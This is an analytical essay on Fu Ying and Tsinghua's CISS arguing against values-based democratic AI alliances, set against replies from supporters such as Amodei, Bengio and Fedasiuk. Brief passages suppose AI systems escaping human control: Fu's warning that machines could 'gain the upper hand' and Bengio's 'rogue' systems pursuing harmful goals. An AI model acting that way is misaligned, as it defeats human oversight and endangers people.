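# Fu Ying and Tsinghua's CISS against democratic AI alliances: the argument and the replies

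## Who Fu Ying and CISS are, and which alliances they oppose

Fu Ying is a Chinese diplomat and former vice foreign minister who writes on the international politics of artificial intelligence. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She and her colleagues there argue against organising AI governance around alliances of democracies. The dispute is largely about whether democracies should first agree on rules among themselves and bring in others later, or whether China should take part from the start. Fu and her colleagues hold that the dangers of AI cross every border, so an alliance that leaves out one of the two leading AI powers cannot manage them. Supporters of such alliances answer that states with shared values can make rules that last, and that the world is safer if democracies keep their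 lead in AI.

### Fu Ying and her colleagues

Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and worked for many years on Asian affairs. Her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*, lists work with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992 and at the embassy in the Philippines, where she became ambassador in 1998. She was ambassador to Australia from 2004 to 2007 and to the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2009, then vice minister until 2013, first for European and later for Asian affairs. For the next five years she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and served as the legislature's spokesperson. By the time CISS opened, she had spent some four decades working in foreign affairs.

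Her work on AI goes back at least to 2019, when she led the drafting of AI principles that included making AI safe and controllable, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). That November, she joined a panel in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Fu recalls in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that she asked there whether China and the United States could work together or would "use technology to weaken or harm one another".

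Four other scholars matter for the argument. One is Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS. CISS's *XIAO Qian* lists eleven years in the foreign ministry, with postings in Russia and Britain, and then a post from 2015 with the legislature's foreign affairs committee, which Fu chaired at the time. Xiao moved to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped build CISS and the university's Institute for AI International Governance, where she is vice dean.

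Sun Chenghao has an academic background in American foreign policy and heads the centre's programme on the United States and the European Union. CISS's *SUN Chenghao* lists a 2023 book on the US-Europe alliance and about a million followers on Weibo, the Chinese social network. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), which Zhu Rongsheng wrote with Xiao in April 2024, lists Zhu as a non-resident fellow, meaning an outside scholar with an affiliation. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai who specialises in cyberspace governance, is also a non-resident fellow, according to CISS's *LU Chuanying*.

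Fu no longer runs the centre day to day. Da Wei, a professor of international relations, is its director. The directory On Think Tanks lists Fu as leader for 2021 and Da for 2023.

### What kind of institution CISS is

CISS was founded on 7 November 2018 and has had a dedicated group of AI experts since 2019. Much of that group's work is Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, whose conclusions do not bind their governments. The centre's main American partner is the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to CISS in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). CISS held four more rounds with European experts in 2024 and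 2025, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva.

Sun writes in the same collection that such talks let scholars, think-tank staff and retired officers keep discussing risk assessment or decisions in a crisis when official relations are strained, and that the agreement they build may later support official negotiations. The participants in the China-Europe series recommended inviting representatives of defence and foreign policy institutions as observers. The American and Chinese governments themselves held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue.

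CISS makes little claim to independence. It says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". In its *2023 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, CISS staff say the aim is to "promote, elucidate, and spread China's perspectives". In *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), its report on the European dialogues, the centre says it takes on research commissions from national ministries, including those of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

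The centre's formal ties extend beyond commissions. Xiang Botao, who heads its management committee, is deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, according to CISS's published staff list. At one CISS forum, a vice minister from the Party's International Department gave the keynote and Fu the closing remarks, according to *Events and News* from the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), a Hong Kong body.

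China's foreign ministry is one of the centre's clients. CISS names the ministries that commission work from it but not the projects or the sums, so the commissions do not show that the ministry ordered any particular article about AI alliances. Government money would not by itself discredit the centre's work, just as the RAND Corporation's reliance on US government contracts for most of its income does not settle whether a RAND study is right.

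The political setting is a better reason for caution. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese academics are a main channel for policy ideas and often advise senior Party leaders. They add that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national objectives. A scholar in that position can probably do much to shape a policy before the leadership settles it, but little to oppose it publicly afterwards. The Carnegie study gives an example of scholars influencing policy. Fu belonged to a small group, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, that worked for years to put catastrophic AI risk on the Chinese agenda. In February 2025 the group got a national body devoted to that risk.

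The essays that CISS published in June 2026 fit this picture, though they are a small sample. Qi Haotian frankly contrasts China's repeated statement that it seeks no AI arms race with what Qi calls the objective reality that neither side is willing to look weak. Lu is also frank, conceding that China's route to advanced AI brings rising coordination costs and breakthroughs that nobody can time. Xiao, by contrast, asks Washington for a "shift in mindset" but asks for no comparable change from Beijing.

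It seems fair to read CISS as a well-informed source for a position close to the Chinese government's, so its agreement with the foreign ministry is not independent confirmation. The biographies can't settle whether its arguments are good. The closeness may even help in Track II dialogues, because American and European participants want to talk to people Beijing listens to.

### The coalitions in question

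A democratic AI coalition is a group of states that coordinates AI rules, technology or supply chains and cites shared democratic values to justify who belongs. Its critics prefer to call it a values-based alliance.

American proposals for such a coalition became quite specific around 2020. Yin and Liu (2021), two scholars at Zhejiang University, surveyed them early in the Biden presidency in *塑造大国竞争的工具* ("A Tool for Shaping Great-Power Competition"). One plan proposed a "T-10" of the United States, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland and Sweden. A "T-12" would have added India and Israel. Members would coordinate how they assessed technology transfers, screened foreign investment and set technical standards, and would agree on which exports to China to restrict. No government ever founded a T-10 or a T-12, but the plans show how easily quite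 different activities get combined in one proposal.

Three of those activities need separating:

- **Agreeing principles** means settling on a text about how governments and companies ought to develop and use AI.
- **Coordinating safety testing** means that public bodies compare their methods for finding out, for instance, whether a model would help a novice launch a cyberattack.
- **Controlling chips and supply chains** means deciding who may buy advanced processors and the machines that make them, and where to build the factories.

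China's absence means something different in each case. China can sign a statement of principles with little risk to anyone. Joint testing is riskier, because the testers have to share methods and sometimes access to models, and a rival could learn from both. A chip restriction aimed at China cannot include China as a member, so objecting to China's exclusion amounts to objecting to the restriction itself.

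Most of the older coalitions mainly produce principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 with the support of 42 governments. Under these non-binding principles, which the OECD revised in May 2024, AI should respect human rights and democratic values. China is not an OECD member, but in June 2019 it and the rest of the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

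Canada and France initiated the Global Partnership on AI to turn those principles into shared research projects. It began in June 2020 with 15 members. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work, and the combined body had 44 members.

The Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) set up a working group on critical technologies in March 2021. It issued technology principles that September, appealing to shared democratic values. AI has stayed a small part of its agenda, and in July 2025 its foreign ministers gave more attention to critical minerals.

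Two groups are harder to classify. The EU and the United States created their Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. Its officials worked on common terms for AI risk, but its other working groups dealt with export controls, investment screening and semiconductor supply. The sixth ministerial meeting, in April 2024, was the last before Donald Trump returned to office, and his administration has dealt with the EU through other channels. The Pentagon convened the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 with 13 countries, including the United States. Defence officials meet there to compare ethical principles and make their military AI systems work together. The partnership publishes little, so outsiders can hardly judge how active it still is.

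Government-backed AI safety institutes carry out safety testing and work on reducing AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had one by February 2025. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they have since run joint testing exercises. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

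China was not among the members. Its counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Fu's circle helped create and which debuted in Paris in February 2025. The comparison is imperfect. The Carnegie study found in June 2025 that the association mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing models itself, although several institutions within it do test models.

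Pax Silica is a supply-chain alliance. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next (Hudson Institute, 2026). The signatories want to depend less on vulnerable suppliers and expand trusted production, in everything from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors. The EU joined on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August. The AI Opportunity Statement, another 2026 text, is about widening access to AI and had 35 signatories.

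In November 2026 ten of the partners, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration that makes protecting AI supply chains a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Pax Silica therefore differs from export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, equipment or models to named countries or firms. Countries set these controls in national law, and the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

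Pax Silica may not be a democratic coalition, since its members Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, writes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that the grouping is labelled a "coalition of capabilities" and gives countries with little else in common a shared project. He still ends by hoping that coalitions of free societies will carry their values abroad along with the technology. The democratic language comes from him and other advocates. The choice of partners has more to do with who owns energy, capital, minerals and factories than with their form of government, so the charge of dividing the world by ideology fits the Quad's principles much better than Pax Silica's membership.

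## The case Fu Ying and CISS make against values-based alliances

No single text by Fu or her colleagues lays out the whole case against values-based alliances. The pieces lie scattered across essays and reports from 2019 to 2026, some about military AI and some about chips and models. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The most serious AI risks cross borders, so no bloc can contain them.
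2. No framework for managing those risks works without both China and the United States.
3. Values-based alliances put a few states at the centre of rule-making, push the rest to the margin and set democracies against autocracies.
4. They help turn AI into a security issue, which makes cooperation on safety hard just when it matters most.
5. The talk of values can serve national advantage.

### Shared risks and the need for China

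Xiao Qian opens Xiao and colleagues' June 2026 collection with two dangers from the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. The first is cyberattack, because AI finds software flaws faster and lowers the skill an attacker needs. In a crisis, a government may also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack by its rival. The second danger is biological, and Xiao worries that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

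Xiao concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, which does not rule out a bloc managing them. A supporter of democratic coalitions could accept everything she writes here and reply that this is why democracies should pool their efforts. The case against alliances therefore depends on showing that China in particular has to be included.

Sun Chenghao asserts this in the same collection, writing that an effective framework "cannot function without the participation of both China and the United States". He cites the two countries' technology, industry and international influence, but denies that he wants a "G2" in which they run things together.

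Lu Chuanying and his doctoral student Cai Yue offer firmer support, though they were making a different point. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The New Stage of China-US AI Competition in the Trump 2.0 Period", 2025), they note that Alibaba's open Qwen models had more than ten thousand derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Rules that only American and European developers follow would not apply to Alibaba, which trained the originals, and a values-based alliance cannot oblige a Chinese company to report a dangerous failure.

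Sun's claim is strongest for military AI and crisis communication, because democracies cannot settle among themselves how Beijing and Washington will interpret each other's accidents. It is much weaker elsewhere. Democracies can agree on principles or test their own companies' models without China, and doing so may well reduce some risks.

### Who sits at the centre

Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi explicitly attack alliances in a March 2023 CISS report, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and New Developments in Global AI Security Governance"). They wrote it in response to a summit on military AI that the Netherlands had hosted a month earlier. Xiao edited the report, and Da Wei, the centre's director, approved it for publication.

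Zhu and Su compare the membership of the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI. They write that the G7 countries, Australia and India belong to the core of all three, while China and Russia only take part in the G20's AI principles. They grant that a small core of countries can agree more easily, but they think this arrangement marginalises other countries' proposals. They accuse the United States of using its central position to build a structure in which a democratic camp confronts an authoritarian one, and they describe three ways it does this.

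One is to write American values into international texts. Their evidence is a speech that Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, gave in May 2019, on the eve of the OECD principles' release. They quote him fairly. In the English text on LittleSis, he announces that "America and like-minded democracies of the world will commit to common AI principles". Zhu and Su add that the OECD text largely matches the tone of the American AI Initiative, an executive order from Trump's first term. Kratsios was pleased by the overlap, according to *America and its economic allies have announced five "democratic" principles for AI*. But the overlap does not prove that the United States wrote the OECD text, which dozens of governments backed.

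Another is to add AI to the work of security alliances. NATO was developing common standards so that its members' AI systems could work together. The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, planned to build test platforms with NATO. Zhu and Su expected the Quad to negotiate a formal AI agreement for the Indo-Pacific. They conclude that Washington is pushing its allies into a new round of military competition.

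This is plausible for NATO and the Five Eyes, which exist to give their members an advantage over rivals. But their example is weak evidence about civilian rules, since nobody expects a military alliance to share its plans with China. The forecast about the Quad now looks wrong, because AI has remained a small part of the group's agenda.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The remaining mechanism is to found new institutions without China, such as the Global Partnership on AI. Zhu and Su write that the United States rallied Western countries behind the partnership and spread talk of China abusing AI. Their own chronology doesn't quite support this, since Canada and France proposed the body and the United States held out against it.

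WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reports that the two governments announced an international panel in December 2018, modeled on the UN's climate panel. Just over a year later, six of the G7 countries had signed up and the United States was "the lone holdout". White House officials thought overcautious rules would slow American companies and that the new body would repeat the OECD's work.

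Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, raised the matter with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019. He argued publicly that you need to set up some rules "if you don't want a Chinese model in western countries", and gave the use of AI to control a population as an example. The English wording appears in The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020).

The most damaging line in CISS's account looks like a mistranslation. In the CISS report, O makes this appeal to Kratsios and then adds a sentence that translates as "but this is aimed at only one country". A Chinese reader would naturally take the country to be China. WIRED printed the English as "there is a common consensus but for one country", and that country is the United States, the only G7 member that was refusing to join. O said this to WIRED in an interview after his trip, not to Kratsios.

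The evidence better supports the rest of the account. When Washington ended its boycott in May 2020, Kratsios told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles were needed to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, according to The Public's Radio's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. American officials had apparently decided that staying out would leave China too much influence, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). The founding statement commits members to "shared democratic values", as summarised in Akin Gump's *Joint Statement on the Creation of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

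So Zhu and Su are wrong about who started the partnership but largely right about how politicians promoted it. The plan was originally modelled on a UN body, but by the time the United States signed, it had become partly a response to China. Supporters of inclusive rules might find this shift more troubling than an American plot, because it could happen without anyone planning it.

### Security language and national advantage

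Securitisation means treating a subject such as AI mainly as a matter of national security, which narrows what governments will discuss with rivals. Xiao worries about its effect on safety work. If officials see every AI advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, a proposal to compare safety methods with the rival looks like a concession. As a result, she writes in the June collection, "safety cooperation becomes politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary".

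Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, uses the example of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to approximate a larger one at much lower cost. She was writing in April, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet had begun to coordinate over the practice. She points out that the law on distillation is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. Yet some American policymakers and companies now discuss it as a threat to national security. If this continues, she expects the technology world to split into "competing blocs", with higher costs and slower innovation for everyone. Developing countries would be worst off, because they would have to either join an ecosystem dominated by a handful of firms and accept its rules, or spend years building their own.

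A congressional report had accused China of stealing AI capabilities. Xiao sets aside whether such accusations are true, writing that these beliefs shape policy "whether fully substantiated or not". They do, but their truth matters for her argument. If Chinese companies did copy American models without permission, their actions caused some of the distrust, and a change of tone in Washington would not remove that part.

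Most of the measures Xiao objects to are also national ones, which the United States could keep without allies. Lu and Cai make the link to alliances by describing American pressure on partners through the "Chip 4", a grouping with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and over the sale of advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. They cite an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that moving production home would raise chip costs by 35 to 65 per cent. They also write that research is dividing, with Europeans and Americans publishing more with each other and Chinese scientists publishing more with colleagues in the Global South.

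Lu and Cai describe a different American policy from the one Zhu and Su attacked two years earlier. They call the second Trump administration's AI policy "de-ethicised", meaning that the administration puts America first, prefers limited alliances and builds them around American industry. The objection to exclusion still applies, because a chip grouping shuts China out whatever language its members use. The complaint about ideology fits much less well, as with Pax Silica.

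Zhu and Su had gone further and questioned the motives behind the values. Developed countries, they write, use "soft rules" (non-binding norms and principles) to build their own advantage. At the Dutch summit, American officials presented their military as a model of responsible AI, and a Pentagon official told Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly set out how it makes sure its military AI is safe and reliable. Zhu and Su don't deny this gap, but they say the United States naturally writes such policies sooner because it has better technology and more combat experience.

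Suspicion about motives is a weak argument, because a rule can serve the country that wrote it and still be a good rule. If seeking influence through rules discredits the OECD's principles, it also discredits China's. Lu and Cai end by urging China to build new "normative advantages" in global AI governance, and they credit Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative with helping to win China a greater say.

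### Fu Ying's own line

In her published writing and speeches on AI since 2019, in English and Chinese, Fu almost always discusses the relationship between China and the United States, and she criticizes American policy. She does not appear to attack alliances of democracies directly, though her colleagues do.

Fu came closest to this argument in November 2019, on the panel with Kissinger and Schmidt. In her speaking notes, which CISS published as *Fu Ying's Remarks on Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2020), she asked whether China and the United States can coexist in the present world system or will "decouple like some people in Washington are trying to push for", thereby "tearing the world apart". She attributed the danger of a divided world to decoupling and didn't mention alliances. She argued that national rules ought to be compatible because AI had grown out of researchers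 in many countries building on one another's work. She also conceded that China should explain itself better. In her view, Americans had misread its 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make China a major innovation centre, not the only one.

Fu later recalled giving Kissinger a sharper reply that year. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she remembers telling him that if countries stay at odds and use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Her 2019 notes make much the same point but do not include this quotation.

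A year after the panel, Fu published a pair of essays with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Her essay in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) is mostly about weapons. She doubted that governments would agree to ban autonomous weapons soon, and preferred to apply existing international law to them. She wrote that security challenges from AI "cannot be solved by any one or two countries alone", which allows a role for other states but doesn't criticize groups they might form.

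By February 2025 Fu's tone had hardened. On a panel with Bengio alongside the Paris AI summit, she said that people in China worry about AI on two levels, its present uses and its future dangers, and proposed a third, "geopolitical interference". She accused the United States of consistently trying to block China's technological progress, and complained that "some major countries" were trying to "shut down collaborative platforms" (CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). She didn't name the countries or the platforms, so her complaint could refer to an alliance that excludes China or just as easily to a cancelled research exchange.

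In an essay for the journal *Horizons*, from late 2025 or later, Fu repeats the charge in more official language. She condemns a "Cold War mentality and zero-sum logic" and writes that major powers must not let narrow self-interest override the interests of humankind, "as seen in certain current U.S. policies". Again she does not mention the OECD, the Quad or the Global Partnership. She probably shares her colleagues' view of alliances, since she founded the centre that published it, but this is an inference.

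### What they want instead

Fu and her colleagues agree more closely on the remedy. They argue that China and the United States should cooperate, states should make rules jointly through the United Nations, and developers should share their models openly.

Sun makes the most specific proposals for cooperation. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun proposes persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then taking it to the UN. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and would rather have experts identify the risks at each step of a launch decision. For non-military AI, he wants a way of grading risks that a broad range of countries can accept. Xiao also proposes channels for reporting major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing.

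The UN matters to them because every state has a seat there. Fu's favourite example is a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which passed by consensus in July 2024 with support from more than 140 countries. At a meeting in Sweden in June 2026, Sun suggested that the two powers coordinate within the UN on safety evaluation and on AI in developing countries, according to CISS's *Sun Chenghao Attends the 33rd Stockholm China Forum* (2026). Xiao, who attended UN meetings in Geneva a month later, reports in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) a common fear there that governance was "increasingly fragmented".

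Sun's plan for nuclear weapons starts with an agreement between two governments, adds three more, and only then goes to the UN. Supporters of democratic coalitions want to follow the same sequence with different founders. Sun can reply that his founders own the dangerous systems. That is a good answer for nuclear weapons, but less obviously so for rules on hiring software or deepfakes, where a smaller country has as much at stake and perhaps more experience of regulating.

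Fu argued in Paris that open-source models let people find and fix flaws sooner, and that the opacity of some large companies' models is the greater worry. Bengio agreed that openness makes problems easier to spot, but answered that bad actors could misuse open models. Lu and Cai add a more strategic reason for openness, which is that code travels without any shipment of hardware, so open models help China get round American restrictions on chips. Fu's position is also convenient for Chinese companies, though that doesn't make her reason insincere. It is hard to reconcile with Xiao's fear of small groups using AI for biological harm, because nobody can take a model back from them once a developer has released it.

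### Where the argument conflicts with its own sources

The G20 is a difficult case for the claim that alliances impose their values on outsiders. The group works by consensus and China is a full member, so China has endorsed the OECD-based AI principles that Zhu and Su treat as a vehicle for American values. Fu cited these principles with approval in her 2020 essay, where she presented Xi's proposal for a G20 meeting to advance them as a sign of China's goodwill.

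Zhu and Su could answer that China signed a text that others had drafted, and that their complaint is about who does the drafting. This fair but narrower point supports bringing China in earlier. It does not show that principles which begin among democracies must stay there, and the G20's adoption is evidence that they can spread.

A separate difficulty is that the EU and the United States disagree about AI policy, as CISS's own work shows. In December 2022 they published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI through their Trade and Technology Council. Within three weeks a CISS team that included Sun had analysed it in *美欧人工智能政策协调进程、挑战及启示* ("US-EU AI Policy Coordination: Progress, Challenges and Lessons", 2022) and found disagreements on almost every issue it examined. American security officials saw AI as an asset in great-power competition, while the EU cared more about ethics and about depending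 less on foreign technology. The EU wanted to regulate before harm occurred, and the United States afterwards. In October 2022 the United States had objected to requiring makers of general-purpose AI to help their customers comply with the EU's AI Act, even by disclosing trade secrets. The two sides also disagreed over privacy and data flows.

The CISS team then advised China to learn from the roadmap. They recommended agreeing on shared terms with other countries, monitoring risks systematically and seeking mutual recognition of safety audits. They noted that the roadmap's vocabulary drew on standards from two international bodies, and suggested that Chinese companies take part in American and European standards work as well.

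Three months later the same centre published a report in which Zhu and Su described a Western circle closed to China. The two reports are partly compatible. Governments that disagree over privacy can still agree to keep a rival out, and the 2022 team recorded that the partners hoped to lead international standards and counter the influence of "non-market economies". But the bloc is hardly united when its members disagree this much, and it is only partly closed, since Chinese companies can join its standards work.

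## The case for democratic AI coalitions and their supporters' replies

Supporters of a democratic AI coalition have different reasons for wanting one, so an objection to one supporter's plan may not apply to another's. Foreign-policy writers in Washington mostly hope that democracies will write the rules for new technology before China does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to build the most powerful systems first. Yoshua Bengio fears AI systems that nobody can control, and in 2023 he thought democracies were more likely to handle the danger sensibly.

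None of these supporters appears to have answered Fu or CISS by name on alliances. Bengio came closest on the Paris panel in February 2025, where Fu poked fun at his safety report, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. But their known disagreement there was about open-source AI. Otherwise, supporters address the Chinese government or critics in general.

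### Writing the rules first

In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, published in Foreign Affairs, Cohen and Fontaine (2020) start from the premise that the internet had not weakened dictators as American policymakers first expected. By 2020, they wrote, China had passed the United States in facial recognition, 5G and commercial drones, among other technologies. The United States still led in AI and chips but had no overall strategy for using them. Democracies, unlike autocracies, had a long habit of working together, so they argued that the United States should form an alliance of "techno-democracies", the T-12, to regain its influence over how people develop and use new technology.

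Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That October, CNAS (2020) published its own plan, with ten countries and the EU as core members. CNAS chose large economies with broad technological abilities and left out India and Israel. A year later, CNAS's *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies* (2021) presented the alliance as an answer to techno-nationalism, in which each country tries to bring its own supply chains home. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, had already given similar official advice in its final report of March 2021, which urged Washington to build a coalition on emerging technology with allies and partners.

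The Australian Strategic Policy Institute published a more urgent version of this argument in The Strategist after Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) grants that Xi's talk of openness will appeal to developing countries. But it expects the rules China exports to ignore human and political rights, and argues that democracies must strengthen AI governance together before Beijing can write the rules. One of its examples is the treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which few countries wanted. If other governments can ignore a Chinese draft that easily, democracies may have more time than the article suggests.

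### Getting the lead

Amodei set out his "entente strategy" in October 2024. The name comes from a paper that the RAND Corporation was about to publish. As Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes it, the plan has roughly four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its AI supply chain, builds quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses the resulting lead, which might be temporary, to gain military superiority.
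3. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy.
4. Its remaining rivals find themselves isolated and accept the same bargain, giving up the contest with democracies.

He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Amodei gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse. Amodei worries that AI removes this limit, because autonomous weapons and automated surveillance need so few people. He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so whoever leads may become impossible to catch. A balance of power wouldn't satisfy him, since several evenly matched blocs could each still repress their own people.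 He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance.

Amodei's June 2026 position, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is somewhat softer about membership. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit other countries that meet its standards, ideally until every country has joined. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other and renounce AI-powered repression. The safety rules are a real addition to the 2024 plan, which was mostly about power.

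Anthropic sells AI, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so Amodei has a commercial interest in part of what he argues for. The supporters are also a small circle. Schmidt and RAND's then president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which calls for work with allies "to secure democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Amodei thanks Matheny, Cuéllar and Fontaine for comments on his June essay. Their agreement is therefore weak as independent confirmation, as is CISS's agreement with China's foreign ministry.

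### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio proposed that democracies cooperate to prevent anyone from dominating. Several of them would pay for a network of independent non-profit laboratories to build defensive AI that could counter "rogue" systems, meaning powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. The labs would share results with each other but keep many of them from the public. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance, because that would start an arms race.

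He wanted several countries involved so that if democracy collapsed in one member state, or a laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, the others would have AI of similar strength. This is a reason to distrust an American monopoly as well as a Chinese one.

Bengio favors democracies because he thinks authoritarian leaders face few checks, so they act too confidently on mistaken beliefs, and that they care more about keeping power than about risks to humanity. He compares them to a machine-learning system that considers only one explanation of its data, and democratic debate to one that weighs every plausible explanation. He doesn't test this appealing analogy against how democracies and autocracies have actually handled dangerous technology.

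Non-democracies would still have a role. An umbrella organisation for the laboratories would coordinate with a global body, perhaps linked to the UN, that set safety standards for all countries. Bengio expected the laboratories to share some of their safety methods with the whole world.

He seems to have kept the idea of a coalition while changing its members and purpose. In November 2025 he and 28 co-authors published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a plan for "bridge powers", middle-sized economies that have substantial AI resources but can't reach the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They want the bridge powers to pool computing, researchers and data and train competitive models together. Their aims include democratic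 values, sovereignty, economic growth and national security.

The new partnership would compete economically, which the 2023 laboratories could not do. It also excludes the United States, on the grounds that a country relying on American or Chinese models risks losing access to them or having its data copied. Bengio was one of many authors, so the memo may not match his view at every point. Like Sun Chenghao, he thinks the United States and China need to agree on keeping the most dangerous uses of AI off the market. He says in an undated Bloomberg interview, which appears in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*, that "the US has to sit down with China."

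### Pax Silica and the price of dependence

Ryan Fedasiuk begins his defence of Pax Silica in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune by arguing that no country makes everything that advanced AI requires. American companies design the leading chips but depend on Taiwan to manufacture them, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for lithography machines and Japan for specialty chemicals. For decades, partners that build on American chips, cloud services and models would find it costly to leave, which Fedasiuk counts as a strength. He adds that only some of the partners will also want to work together on shared values, for example by building models that do not censor.

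Abecassis and colleagues would call the same arrangement dependency, and an example followed within months. On 12 June 2026, a day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Fedasiuk himself warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats its partners as vassals.

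### "Ideology already divides AI"

Writers at CISS accuse democratic alliances of splitting the world along ideological lines. Supporters reply that Beijing has already built ideology into its AI. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to block content that might subvert state power or damage the national image. Developers therefore have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, and the filtering can remain when foreigners adopt the model.

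In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) gathers evidence for the claim in the title. In tests, leading Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang or Taiwan, or repeated the official line. Three European assessments also found distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the distortion isn't limited to China's domestic affairs. In Uganda, developers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 (trained it further on their own material) to make a chatbot in local languages. It echoed Beijing's views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Some foreign companies that deployed a DeepSeek model tried and failed to remove its pro-Party bias, and others didn't try.

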